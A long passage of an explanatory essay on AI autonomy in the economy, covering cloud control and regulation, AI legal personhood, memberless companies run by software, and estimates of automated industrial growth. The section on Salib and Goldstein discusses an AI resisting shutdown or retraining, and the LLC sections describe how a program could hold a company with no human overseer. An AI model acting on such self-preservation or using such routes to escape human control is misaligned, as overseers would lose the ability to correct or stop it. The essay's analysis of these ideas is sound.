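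Automation of the cloud itself could eventually weaken human control more than any of these. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of address records in each region, far too many for people to update by hand, and AWS calls the automation "crucial". When it failed in October 2025, people repaired the addresses themselves, and AWS then disabled the automation worldwide until it could be fixed. This is good evidence that people can control a fairly simple program, but weaker evidence about a future cloud in which AI systems also diagnose the failures, write the repairs and manage the tools that engineers would use to intervene. If the engineers lost the skill or the access to do this work themselves, the company would still own the controls but might have nobody who could use them safely.

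Because most AI businesses depend on the cloud, they don't control their own infrastructure, and someone can usually switch them off. But this dependence doesn't give people control over the businesses' decisions. Andon Labs' agents, for example, can choose the stock and write the staff rota on rented computers without anyone at Amazon or Google knowing.

### The providers' market power

Cloud companies also have power over human customers, and regulators have spent years trying to reduce it. *Cloud services market investigation*, an inquiry by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that ran from October 2023 to July 2025, found that AWS and Microsoft had significant market power. Two reasons were egress fees, which customers pay to move their data out of a provider's cloud, and the technical difficulty of running one application across two clouds. The CMA also found that Microsoft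 charged Amazon and Google much more for some of its business software than it charged customers on its own cloud, Azure. This made Azure's rivals more expensive for anyone who needed that software.

The inquiry recommended investigating both companies for "strategic market status", a legal label that would let the CMA impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board put that off, accepted voluntary changes from the companies instead, and opened an investigation only into Microsoft's business software. In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, the law firm Macfarlanes called this "a surprise move" and asked whether the CMA was making too little use of its new powers.

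By October, AWS and Microsoft had voluntarily dropped the fees for customers who leave and had connected their data centres directly to those of rivals, starting with Google, according to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026). The CMA still wants customers to be able to manage logins and move systems between clouds more easily. It began collecting evidence from developers on these points on November 19, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026), and plans another update in spring 2027. A final decision on Microsoft's software is due by February 13, 2027, according to the CMA's *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets*.

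On December 8, 2026, the European Union made AWS and Azure the first cloud services subject to its Digital Markets Act, a law that puts extra duties on large "gatekeeper" companies. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* says that proprietary features make it hard for customers to leave, and that the companies' large investments in AI reinforce their position. Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, and either can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover if it doesn't. Kirkwood points out that few of the law's articles were written with the cloud in mind, and the Commission is still investigating how well they fit.

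Making it easier to leave a cloud provider would reduce the provider's market power, but it would also weaken its ability to stop a customer by cutting off service. Parler took about a month to find a new host. An AI business with portable systems and no exit fees might need only an afternoon, especially since the CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the work of switching. Easier switching may well be worth this loss of control, because it also protects customers such as a hospital whose provider fails. But a government that wanted both competition and a reliable way to stop a dangerous AI business would need providers to share information about customers they had cut off, which would give the providers a new kind of joint power.

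### Is it rent?

The economist Yanis Varoufakis argues in *Technofeudalism* (2023) that this sort of power has already replaced capitalism. The owners of "cloud capital", his term for networked machines and software that shape people's behaviour, no longer depend mainly on market profits, he says. Instead, they charge for access to the places where others have to trade. He compares sellers on Amazon's store and developers in Apple's app store to vassals who pay a lord for the use of his land, and ordinary users to serfs, because their clicks and posts improve the system without pay. His "cloud" includes online shops and social media as well as rented computing.

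Rent here means income from controlling access to something, beyond what is needed to supply it. Egress fees look partly like rent. Under pressure from regulators, both companies dropped them for departing customers and kept supplying the service, so the fees probably weren't all needed to cover its costs. The companies may, however, recover some of the money through other prices. Microsoft's higher software charges to its rivals also look like rent.

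The writer Evgeny Morozov answered an earlier version of the argument in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022). He objects that the big technology companies behave like capitalists, investing heavily in research and equipment to produce services and beat their competitors. Cloud companies are spending enormous sums on data centres, whereas a feudal lord could collect his dues without building anything. Amazon's share of the market has also been falling. According to TechInsights, the quarterly cloud revenue of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in two years, although that was little more than 1 percent of the market.

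Morozov argues more convincingly that this is still capitalism than Varoufakis does that it has been replaced. But the fees cloud companies charge matter more here than what the system is called, and capitalist firms can collect rent too. Varoufakis is right that a business that can't reach its customers or run its software without a particular company has to accept many of that company's terms. An AI business would be in the same position, and some of its earnings would go to the owners of the cloud, even if no person directed its work.

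### Control by a few firms

"Human control" of the cloud usually means control by a small number of executives and engineers, and by the governments that can give them orders. Most people have no part in it. They can't switch off an AI system in someone else's data centre, and they often can't change provider because their employer, bank or hospital chose it. Patients affected by the Microsoft outage, for example, could only wait for service to return.

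The two kinds of control can conflict. A cloud company that earns money from AI businesses has less reason to switch them off than the people who bear the consequences, and it could use its control over AI to strengthen its position against customers and rivals. Shareholders could in principle object, but their control is limited. If the providers' executives could stop every AI system on earth, humans would control the economy in the narrowest sense, but most people would still have no say over it.

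Everyone else can influence cloud companies mainly through regulators, whose reach depends on where the companies are based. The European Commission can fine Amazon and Microsoft, but both answer first to American law. If the US government ordered them to cut off a European customer, or forbade them to cut off an American AI business, European voters could do little about it quickly. European providers hold about 15 percent of the market, so many European customers who were cut off would also struggle to find enough computing capacity in Europe.

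## Can an AI system own property and make contracts?

No AI system can yet own property or make a contract in its own name under American law, so an AI business belongs to some person or company other than the cloud company that can usually switch it off. Of the five kinds of independence, legal independence looks like the easiest for governments to deny, since they only have to leave the law as it is, but this restriction may also be the easiest to get around.

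Only a legal person can own property. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, the law professor Shawn Bayern (2019) defines a legal person as anything the law recognises well enough for it to do basic legal business, such as owning land, signing a contract or suing somebody. It doesn't have to be conscious. A company is a legal person because legislatures have passed laws that create one whenever somebody files the right form. Shareholders own the company, but the company itself owns its warehouse and bank balance. American legislatures have passed no such law for software. AI systems aren't legal persons, and according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), lawyers haven't settled whether they are products, services or something else.

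### Contracts made by software

Software can still make contracts that bind the people behind it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. The act covers any program that acts without a person reviewing what it does, so it applied to automatic ordering between firms long before AI shopping agents existed. Under the Massachusetts version, the General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A federal law, the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, also protects contracts that programs make if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

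If Luna, the AI shop manager, orders too many candles, the law therefore treats the order much as if someone at Andon Labs had placed it. A seller may have to prove whose program it was dealing with. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* explains that the seller can use any kind of evidence, including a security check, so the fingerprint scan in ChatGPT Wallet should make this easy to prove.

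If a shopping agent gave its user no chance to prevent or correct a mistake, the user may be able to cancel the purchase. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that companies can't remove this right in their terms of service, and thinks it is partly why many shopping agents still ask for confirmation. This consumer rule predates Google's first shopping tools and is helping to keep people in charge of what their agents buy, though a brief chance to cancel would probably satisfy it.

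Companies sometimes try to avoid responsibility for what their software tells people. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to another page on the site, the airline didn't give the discount after the trip. Air Canada refused to pay, arguing that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said.

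*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot just part of Air Canada's website and ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

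The law firm Jones Walker points out that the ruling doesn't bind American courts and came from a simple dispute, but thinks an AI system's autonomy is unlikely to be a complete defence. Rivers decided the case on negligence. If a more capable agent harmed a customer in a way that nobody at the company could have foreseen, the customer might struggle to prove that anyone had been negligent.

### A company with nobody in it

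These rules all look for a person or company behind the program. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggested a way for a program to have a company but no person. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a flexible American form of company whose owners are called members. Its operating agreement is a private contract that can say almost anything about how the company makes decisions. The procedure has four steps:

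1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program's hardware, and any rights in its code, to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

The company is still a legal person, so it can buy a house or hire a lawyer, but it has no members and the program makes its decisions. The program owns nothing itself, but controlling a company that can own property is just as useful for most purposes.

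Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Under the model LLC law that a number of states have copied, a company normally has to dissolve after 90 consecutive days without members. Wyoming's rules let the last member name a new one within that time, according to Dilendorf's *Forming and operating a Wyoming DAO LLC* (2021). Bayern argues that the 90-day limit is only a default that the operating agreement can change. Even after dissolution, the company would continue to exist until somebody sold its assets and settled its debts. This can take years, and the program might run the company in the meantime.

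Matt Scherer doubts that courts would allow an LLC to have no members. New York law defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", and he argues that a company without members is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that Virginia lets people register LLCs with no members and sets no default deadline for adding any. Other states have similar rules so that lawyers can keep companies "on the shelf" for future owners. But a judge could easily treat a company designed never to have an owner differently from one waiting for an owner.

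Bayern's argument about timing is more persuasive. Suppose a company controlled by a program buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out about the program eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. It isn't clear what wrong the neighbours have suffered, or who should get the house if a court dissolves the company. In the same eight months, an online business controlled by a program could have made millions of sales that no court would want to undo.

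If courts required a company to have members, the founder could set up two companies, make each a member of the other, and then withdraw from both. Or the founder could recruit human members and make them powerless. Bayern imagines 1,000 strangers who each get a small payment to join, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. Twenty of them get a further payment to always vote no, so no change can pass.

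One permissive state might be enough, because American courts generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), Bayern says that new laws in Vermont and Wyoming come close to protecting such companies outright.

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts Bayern's argument and finds it alarming. A company controlled by a program would let the program trade and build up wealth without revealing that it was a program. LoPucki expects these companies to do best in crime, because the police can't arrest a program. A ban would be hard to enforce, because most American states didn't know who controlled the companies they registered, and a company could easily move its registration somewhere more lenient.

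Registration is a fairly weak check. The model law asks for basic details, such as the company's name, its address and an agent to receive legal papers, and the operating agreement stays private. Banks are a bigger obstacle because they ask for passports or social security numbers, which no program has, and card networks require a business registration and a tax number, as *The Agent Economy* points out. An LLC could supply the registration, but banks usually also ask which people own or control a company, and a memberless company could not truthfully name anyone.

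The company would still be subject to the law. Customers could sue it, regulators could restrict it and the state could dissolve it. It would lose any lawsuit it failed to answer, so Bayern suggests that the founder put a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

### What a program can do with a wallet

A program can hold cryptocurrency without a bank account. Whoever has a wallet's private key, a secret number that authorises payments, can spend the money in the wallet, and a program can generate a key without giving anyone a name. Once somebody has funded the wallet, the program can use the x402 payment protocol to buy data and other digital services, according to *The Coming Era of Autonomous Economies* (Tomar, 2026), though the sums have been small so far.

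A court might not treat the program as the owner of the money in its wallet. If the program's developer went bankrupt, creditors would presumably claim the money as the developer's property, regardless of who or what held the key. They might win and still be unable to collect, because a court can't make a blockchain payment without the key. If a supplier took the program's money and delivered nothing, the program couldn't sue to get it back.

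*The Agent Economy* proposes to replace courts with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold a payment and release it under set conditions. One agent could deposit a fee and hire another to do a calculation, and the code would release the fee on receiving proof that the work was correct. This should work well for calculations. But the code can't verify that a café's barista turned up for work unless it relies on somebody to report it, and it can't make anyone return stolen goods or pay compensation beyond the deposit.

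Borrowing is difficult too, because a lender can't take an agent to court. The paper suggests that agents pledge their reputations as collateral. That would deter an agent that had spent years building a good record from defaulting, but one that had just created a new identity would have little to lose.

### Would property rights make AI systems cooperate?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) argue that advanced AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for harm in their own names. They want to prevent a war between people and machines. They have in mind future systems that are at least as capable as people and have some goals that people don't share.

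Under present law, an advanced AI system would belong to the company that made it. If, for example, the system shared 40 percent of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80 percent, the company would want to switch it off or retrain it. The system would have reason to resist, since either would stop it from achieving its goals. People would then try harder to shut it down.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to war. Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 3 to each side and war is worth 1, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Attacking a peaceful opponent then yields 4 instead of 3, and attacking a hostile one yields 1 instead of 0. Both sides therefore attack, and each gets 1 when it could have had 3.

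The obvious legal remedies don't work well in this model. Threatening punishment does little to deter a system that already expects people to switch it off. A right not to be switched off helps the system only by making people worse off, and people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more powerful. A peace treaty would also fail, because a breach would eliminate one of the parties and make a lawsuit impossible.

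Salib and Goldstein propose billions of small bargains, such as trading computing power for a cancer cure. Each bargain leaves both sides slightly better off, and a war would end them all. In the example, if trade adds 2 to what each side gets from peace, peace is worth 5 to each, more than the 4 a side would get by attacking a peaceful opponent. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Trade makes peace stable once both sides expect it, but it doesn't by itself create that expectation.

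The strongest reply is that trade requires people to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to sell for longer than many think, because of comparative advantage: even if AI systems were better at every task, their time might be so valuable that they would gain by leaving some work to people. This is a good reason to expect some gains from trade to remain, but those gains could still be smaller than what the systems could get by force. If trade with people added only 0.5 in the example, peace would be worth 3.5 and attacking would again be the better choice. Salib and Goldstein concede that the rights they propose are not a complete solution.

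AI Frontiers raises a different worry, that AI systems could use property rights to build up wealth and political power at everyone else's expense. It also notes that fines deter companies partly because the people inside them fear prison or angry shareholders. Neither would deter an AI system, though it might obey the law to keep the money and computing power it needs for its goals. The Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues for the same rights on economic grounds.

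### Laws against AI personhood

American legislators, by contrast, are moving to deny AI systems legal personhood. Lawmakers in 12 states have introduced bills to do so since 2022, according to AI Frontiers. Idaho passed the first that year, in a law that also covers animals and "environmental entities". North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee's bill passed the state Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), and became law in spring 2026.

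Other bills had not become law by September 2026. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A Wisconsin bill would also have stopped AI systems from marrying. Kentucky state representative Adrielle Camuel proposed the newest bill, which would also prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

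The four laws change little for now, because AI systems already had no rights. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood later. They also have little effect on Bayern's company, since they don't address whether software can run a company that is already a legal person. Bills before the Ohio Legislature and the Missouri House of Representatives go further and would bar AI systems from serving as company directors or managers. But Bayern's program wouldn't need to hold either position, because the operating agreement would require the company to follow the program's decisions. A court could still decide that this amounted to managing the company.

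The Office of Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) outlines a draft federal bill that would let people appoint software agents to act for them. The bill would make agents more useful without making them legal persons. President Trump has pushed to avoid separate AI rules in each state, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

### A human name on the paperwork

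The law makes it hard for an AI system to do business entirely alone. Without a legal person behind it, the system can't sign an enforceable lease, sue a customer or, in most cases, open a bank account. But it needs little human help to get past these obstacles, because the person who signs the forms doesn't have to understand the business or make its decisions. Limited liability usually protects the signer from the company's debts, so finding someone willing to sign may not cost much.

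The signature still gives that person power over the company. The sole member of an ordinary LLC can rewrite its operating agreement and take its money at any time, which is why Bayern works so hard to remove the members or limit their power. An AI system whose company had a single human owner would depend on that owner's continued cooperation, even if the owner never looked at the accounts.

Governments could require every company to name a person who can overrule its software and is held responsible for failing to do so. This would probably do more to keep companies under human direction than declaring that software isn't a legal person. But it would work only if states checked who controlled the companies they registered, and LoPucki's account suggests that most states do almost no such checking now.

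## How fast could automated industry reproduce itself?

A program with a company and a wallet could buy machines, but people would still have to build most of them. At Fanuc's plant near Mount Fuji, robots have assembled other robots around the clock since 2001, according to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025), but the company still needs motors, chips, steel and electricity from industries that employ many people. An AI economy could do without human labour only if machines ran that whole chain, from the mines to the assembly line, and made enough new equipment to replace what wore out. It could then grow no faster than its self-reproduction rate, the highest growth rate an economy can reach when all its surplus goes into making more of its own productive equipment.

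### Input-output tables

Economists can estimate this rate from input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. A statistical agency asks businesses what they bought and from whom, then adds up the answers. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that went into a year's aluminium. Dividing each entry by the value of that aluminium gives the amount of each input needed to make a dollar's worth.

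Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

These recipes leave out equipment. A smelter uses up its ore but still has its furnace at the end of the year, and an economy that wants twice as much aluminium must build a second furnace. The calculation therefore needs another table, which lists the equipment each industry must own. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. At that rate all the industries grow in step, and the economy satisfies

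*x* = *Ax* + *gBx*.

Here *x* lists each industry's yearly output, *A* gives the inputs each industry uses up per unit of output, *B* gives the equipment it needs per unit of output, and *g* is the growth rate. The equation divides everything the economy makes between what production uses up and new equipment. It leaves nothing for people to consume, so *g* is a maximum.

### An economy with two industries

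Suppose an economy makes only machines (including robots) and materials. The first two rows below are *A* and the last two are *B*.

| Per unit of yearly output | Making machines | Making materials |
|---|---|---|
| Machines used up | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Materials used up | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Machines needed as equipment | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Materials needed as equipment | 0 | 0 |

Materials don't serve as equipment, so the economy should make only as much material as the two industries use up. If it makes *m* machines and *t* units of material, then *t* = 0.3*m* + 0.2*t*, so output settles at 8 machines for every 3 units of material.

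Making that output uses up 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 machines and leaves 6.9 for expansion. The two industries together need 0.7 × 8 + 1.4 × 3 = 9.8 machines as equipment. Adding 6.9 a year to a stock of 9.8 gives a growth rate *g* of 6.9 ÷ 9.8, or about 0.70 a year. Each new machine immediately starts helping to make others, so output doubles in ln 2 ÷ *g*, or about 0.98 years.

If people take half the surplus for themselves, say as cars and domestic robots, only 3.45 machines a year go into expansion. Growth falls to 0.35 a year and output takes about two years to double.

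The proportions also affect the growth rate. An economy that makes 4 units of material with its 8 machines starts out growing at only 0.61 a year, because some of its equipment is making material that nobody can use. Real economies are much further from the ideal proportions, because they have a lot of equipment for making things that a growing population of machines wouldn't need.

### Binder's estimate for the United States

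Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made this calculation for the whole American economy in a series of articles in 2026. He used the government's most recent detailed tables, which are for 2017 and cover 402 industries (the technical version uses 398). He assumed that AI systems and robots could do all human work and that technology and production methods otherwise stayed the same.

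In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of the series, Binder assumes that workers are replaced by mass-produced robot bodies that cost $30,000 each and work nearly all the time. At $30 an hour, each robot does about $260,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in around six weeks. He also assumes that one $425,000 data-centre server can do the thinking of more than a hundred workers. That figure depends on an estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, and the top of its plausible range is 10,000 times the bottom.

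The table gives his results as doubling times in months, with each row adding to the one above.

| Assumption | Plants run as they do now | Wartime staffing, day and night | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy need twice the equipment | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Equipment takes a month to start work, buildings six months | 18 | 14 | 9 |
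| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, because robots could do maintenance faster than human crews but equipment would still have to cool down. This implies a doubling time of about a year if the economy reinvests everything. The last row uses a standard model of how much people save, with one illustrative set of values.

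Most factories take one or two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. The effective delay to growth is only about half the construction time, because builders install materials throughout the project, including just before the factory opens. Even with effective delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, an economy with wartime staffing would double in about 18 months.

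Today's economy grows far more slowly than an automated one could, mainly because it can't manufacture workers. There is little point in building a factory that nobody can staff, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An economy growing at the maximum rate would devote about 20 percent of its output to construction (now 5 percent), 17 percent to machinery (now 1 percent), and only 1.4 percent to robots.

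In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computer chips lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if plants run as they do now, and from 0.88 to 1.5 years with wartime staffing. Binder claims that even a rise this large wouldn't affect growth significantly, but his figures don't really support that. The two-industry economy shows how a small item can matter this much. If robots were a tenth of the equipment and became ten times as costly to make, the industries would need the equivalent of 18.6 machines instead of 9.8, and growth would fall from 0.70 to 0.37 a year, which would still be extraordinarily fast.

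Binder also tried coarser tables for 18 rich countries. If labour were free, they would double in 1.3 years on average, excluding two with unreliable figures. Germany, the slowest, would take 1.8 years. Vienneau's older *The Maximum Rate Of Growth Around The World* set wages to zero in tables for 2001 and found a maximum growth rate of 107 percent a year for the United States, which also means doubling in about a year. But the agreement is probably a coincidence, because Vienneau counted only the inputs that industries use up, not their equipment. The same omission in the two-industry example would make output triple each year instead of doubling. His method also ranks Peru first and puts China at 54 percent, half the American rate.

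### Starting from the present economy

An economy can grow at its self-reproduction rate only once it has the right mix of industries. To estimate how long reaching that mix would take, Binder modelled the change from today's economy using 71 broader industries. He found that total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

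In this model, people keep at least their present standard of living, so the economy can't stop making food and clothes to make robots. If it invested half its output and new equipment took six months to start work, energy production would take 4.3 years to double, even with plants running day and night. Electricity grows slowly because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment for each unit it produces. Machinery and metals could expand much faster, partly because the United States makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth would require.

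Some workers might benefit in the early years. Binder expects investors to bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods and could draw more people into factories. These workers would have considerable market power while robots were scarce, even though they would be building the robots that would replace them.

### Different methods, and the energy limit

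Binder thinks the true maximum is higher than his main estimate, because manufacturers designed today's methods around human workers and their wages. An automated mine doesn't need offices, payroll software or trucks with driver's cabs. If the economy doubles every year, it also makes little sense to build a machine that lasts 30 years when a cheaper one would last five. Later parts of the series try to quantify these effects.

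Older production methods may suit robots better than current ones. The growth rate that free labour would allow has more than halved in the United States since 1947, because firms replaced workers with equipment. If robot labour were cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment could be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more equipment. With such changes, Binder's central estimate for the doubling time is four to eight months. This estimate is less reliable than the first because it combines several uncertain effects and requires matching goods across seventy years of statistics.

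Energy seems to be the tightest limit. A power industry can't double until it has produced enough energy to build a second copy of itself, including the energy its suppliers use. In an all-electric economy with present-day solar panels, this takes nearly 1.6 years, far longer than the equivalent time for any other industry Binder compared. This would limit the whole economy to doubling about every 17 months.

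Better solar equipment could greatly loosen this limit. Binder estimated that a minimal system, with very thin panels that need to last only a year, could reproduce itself in ten days to a month. The design uses a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and the estimate covers only energy. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer and more complicated supply chains, which could be slower to reproduce, so the whole economy might take much more than a month to double.

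### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had reached a similar figure by rougher methods the year before, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note. They use "industrial explosion" to mean a loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, and they expect it to come in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People might wear cameras and microphones so that AI systems could watch them work and tell them what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar guess that physical output could rise about tenfold. They guess that more productive workers could double output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. The tripling looks optimistic compared with the 17 percent gain that consultants achieved in the mills near Mumbai.

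In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar note that American manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital each year, which suggests that the capital could copy itself in two years. They shorten this to about one year because automated plants could run at night and AI could manage them better, though their appendix concludes more cautiously with "a few years". They also expect growth to speed up with experience. If the cost of making robots falls as it has for other goods, the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

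The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at close to the limits of physics and double in number within days or weeks. The main evidence comes from biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This shows that creatures with brains can multiply quickly, but it doesn't show that machines capable of building a steel industry could multiply as fast.

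This note and Binder's work both show why a robot can pay for itself much faster than an economy can double. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a robot costs $100,000 and finds that it would pay for itself in six months. But that price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made the robot, because a slow-growing economy can spread the factory's cost over many years. An economy that doubles every year has to build a new factory for every existing one almost at once. Davidson and Hadshar start from a payback time of five months and, mainly for this reason, raise their estimate to between one and two years before allowing for cheaper AI labour.

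### The condition for robots to make robots

Growth of this kind is possible only if robots can produce more robot work than they use up. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, state the condition exactly. Measure all costs in hours of robot work, and let robots do every task in the robot industry. Then suppose that machinery becomes almost free. Robots can reproduce if it still takes less than one hour of robot work to supply one more hour of it. In symbols, for a robot industry with a single task, the condition is

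lim *c*(*η*, 1/*ν*) < 1 as *η* → 0,

where *c* is the cost of an hour of robot work, *η* is the rent on machinery and *ν* is how much of the task a robot does in an hour.

In their simplest example, an hour of human labour in the robot industry can supply at most two hours of robot work, however much machinery the worker has. An hour of work by a robot at a fraction *ν* of human speed can therefore supply at most 2*ν* hours. If *ν* is 0.4, each hour of robot work supplies at most 0.8 hours of new robot work, so the industry always needs people. If *ν* is 0.6, each hour can supply up to 1.2 hours, and the industry can do without them. The robots in this example need to be only slightly more than half as productive as people.

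The threshold depends on how easily machinery can replace labour. If it can do so easily enough, even very poor robots meet the threshold. If robots fall short, the example economy eventually stops growing and workers keep half of its income. If they meet it, and some households are patient enough to keep investing, income grows without limit and the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, falls towards zero. Wages can still rise while the labour share falls.

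Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, find a related threshold by treating humanoid robots as a population. Robots can increase their own numbers only if they build new robots faster than old ones retire. If a tenth retired every year, a hundred robots would have to build more than ten a year. The paper separately counts robots built in human-run factories, which alone account for the billion humanoids in its 2050 scenario. The world could therefore have a billion robots even if robots couldn't reproduce.

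### How solid is the ceiling?

Fixed recipes probably make Binder's main estimate too low, as his later work suggests, but they also leave out some inputs. His equipment table covers machines and buildings, but not the kind of know-how that firms spent years building up when they adopted electric motors and computers. In a reply to readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he says he assumes the research needed to create AI and robot workers is already complete. He concedes that growth could be much slower for a while if the AI needed a thousand times as much computing as he assumes.

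The tables are also in dollars, not tonnes or kilowatt-hours. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because counting the two-industry economy's materials in half-units would change the entries in *A* and *B* but not the growth rate. Binder argues that his categories are narrow enough for dollars to follow physical quantities closely.

Doubling times estimated from prices can mislead when those prices reflect something other than the product. Ireland, for example, appears able to double in 0.6 years, but only because multinational companies report profits there, which makes its output look large compared with the equipment in the country. Binder excludes Ireland for this reason. The American figures could contain similar distortions that are too small to notice.

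One reader objected that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year might be very hard, since the industry is complicated and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, but he admitted that he hadn't looked into it in detail and that a larger industry could contain a hidden bottleneck. American tables are probably a poor guide to chip production, because most specialised AI chips come from Taiwan.

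Raw materials other than oil look like a smaller obstacle. Iron is plentiful. Copper is scarcer, and the average ore has fallen from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to 0.5 percent today. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that mining a tonne of copper would take about 3.3 times as much equipment in an economy ten times the present size, though aluminium could replace copper in many uses. The remaining oil could probably supply one more copy of today's buildings and machines, but not four more.

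Coal would last much longer, but burning it would do terrible damage to the climate. Switching to nuclear power, or to solar power with batteries, would lengthen the doubling time from under a year to about a year and a half, even at the lower prices expected for 2030 and without counting construction delays. The solar figure assumes four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees is not enough.

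The premise that AI can do all the work matters far more than any of these. Binder says that current systems aren't close to this and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. If even a few essential tasks aren't automated, they can limit total output. In a model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, for example, total output stays finite even when the output of some tasks is unlimited. The calculation also assumes there is demand for all those machines, since it reinvests the surplus without accounting for who would buy the result.

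Binder's figure is therefore an upper limit on growth if full automation happens, not a forecast that it will. Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that they are implicitly predicting full automation won't happen, which is "a claim about technology rather than economics". This is a fair reply, but it also applies to Binder's own estimate, because input-output tables can't show whether or when robots will be good enough. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

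### Growing fast under human direction

Von Neumann's equation applies no matter who makes the decisions. The military planners who used Leontief's tables wanted to expand industry as fast as possible while keeping command of it. People could likewise choose the goals of a fully automated economy, approve its main projects and keep the power to stop them. They could also lose command long before full automation, in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, when AI directs human workers but the economy still can't run without them.

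People would also have far more time to react than the owners of trading programs had in 2010. If a law required six months of human review for every new building, and the materials sat idle in the meantime, the effective delay for buildings would rise from six months to a year. With wartime staffing and short delays for equipment, by Binder's figures, this would reduce growth from 0.66 to 0.59 a year and raise the doubling time from under 13 months to about 14.

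That is a small loss for an economy with no rivals. But growth compounds, so if two countries started with economies of the same size and only one kept the reviews, the other's economy would be about twice as large after ten years. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another, and this competition would also give them a reason to shorten the reviews or hand them over to AI.

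## What physical work would still need people?

Binder's doubling times assume that machines can do every physical job. One way to judge how close machines are to this is Ajeya Cotra's test of a self-sufficient AI population, which could keep multiplying if every human died. The population includes the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support the AI systems.

Today's AI systems would fail the test. As Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence, if people stopped working in any major sector of the economy, that sector's output would fall to zero. Tractors and harvesters let a farmer grow far more, but a farm with no people working on it still produces nothing.

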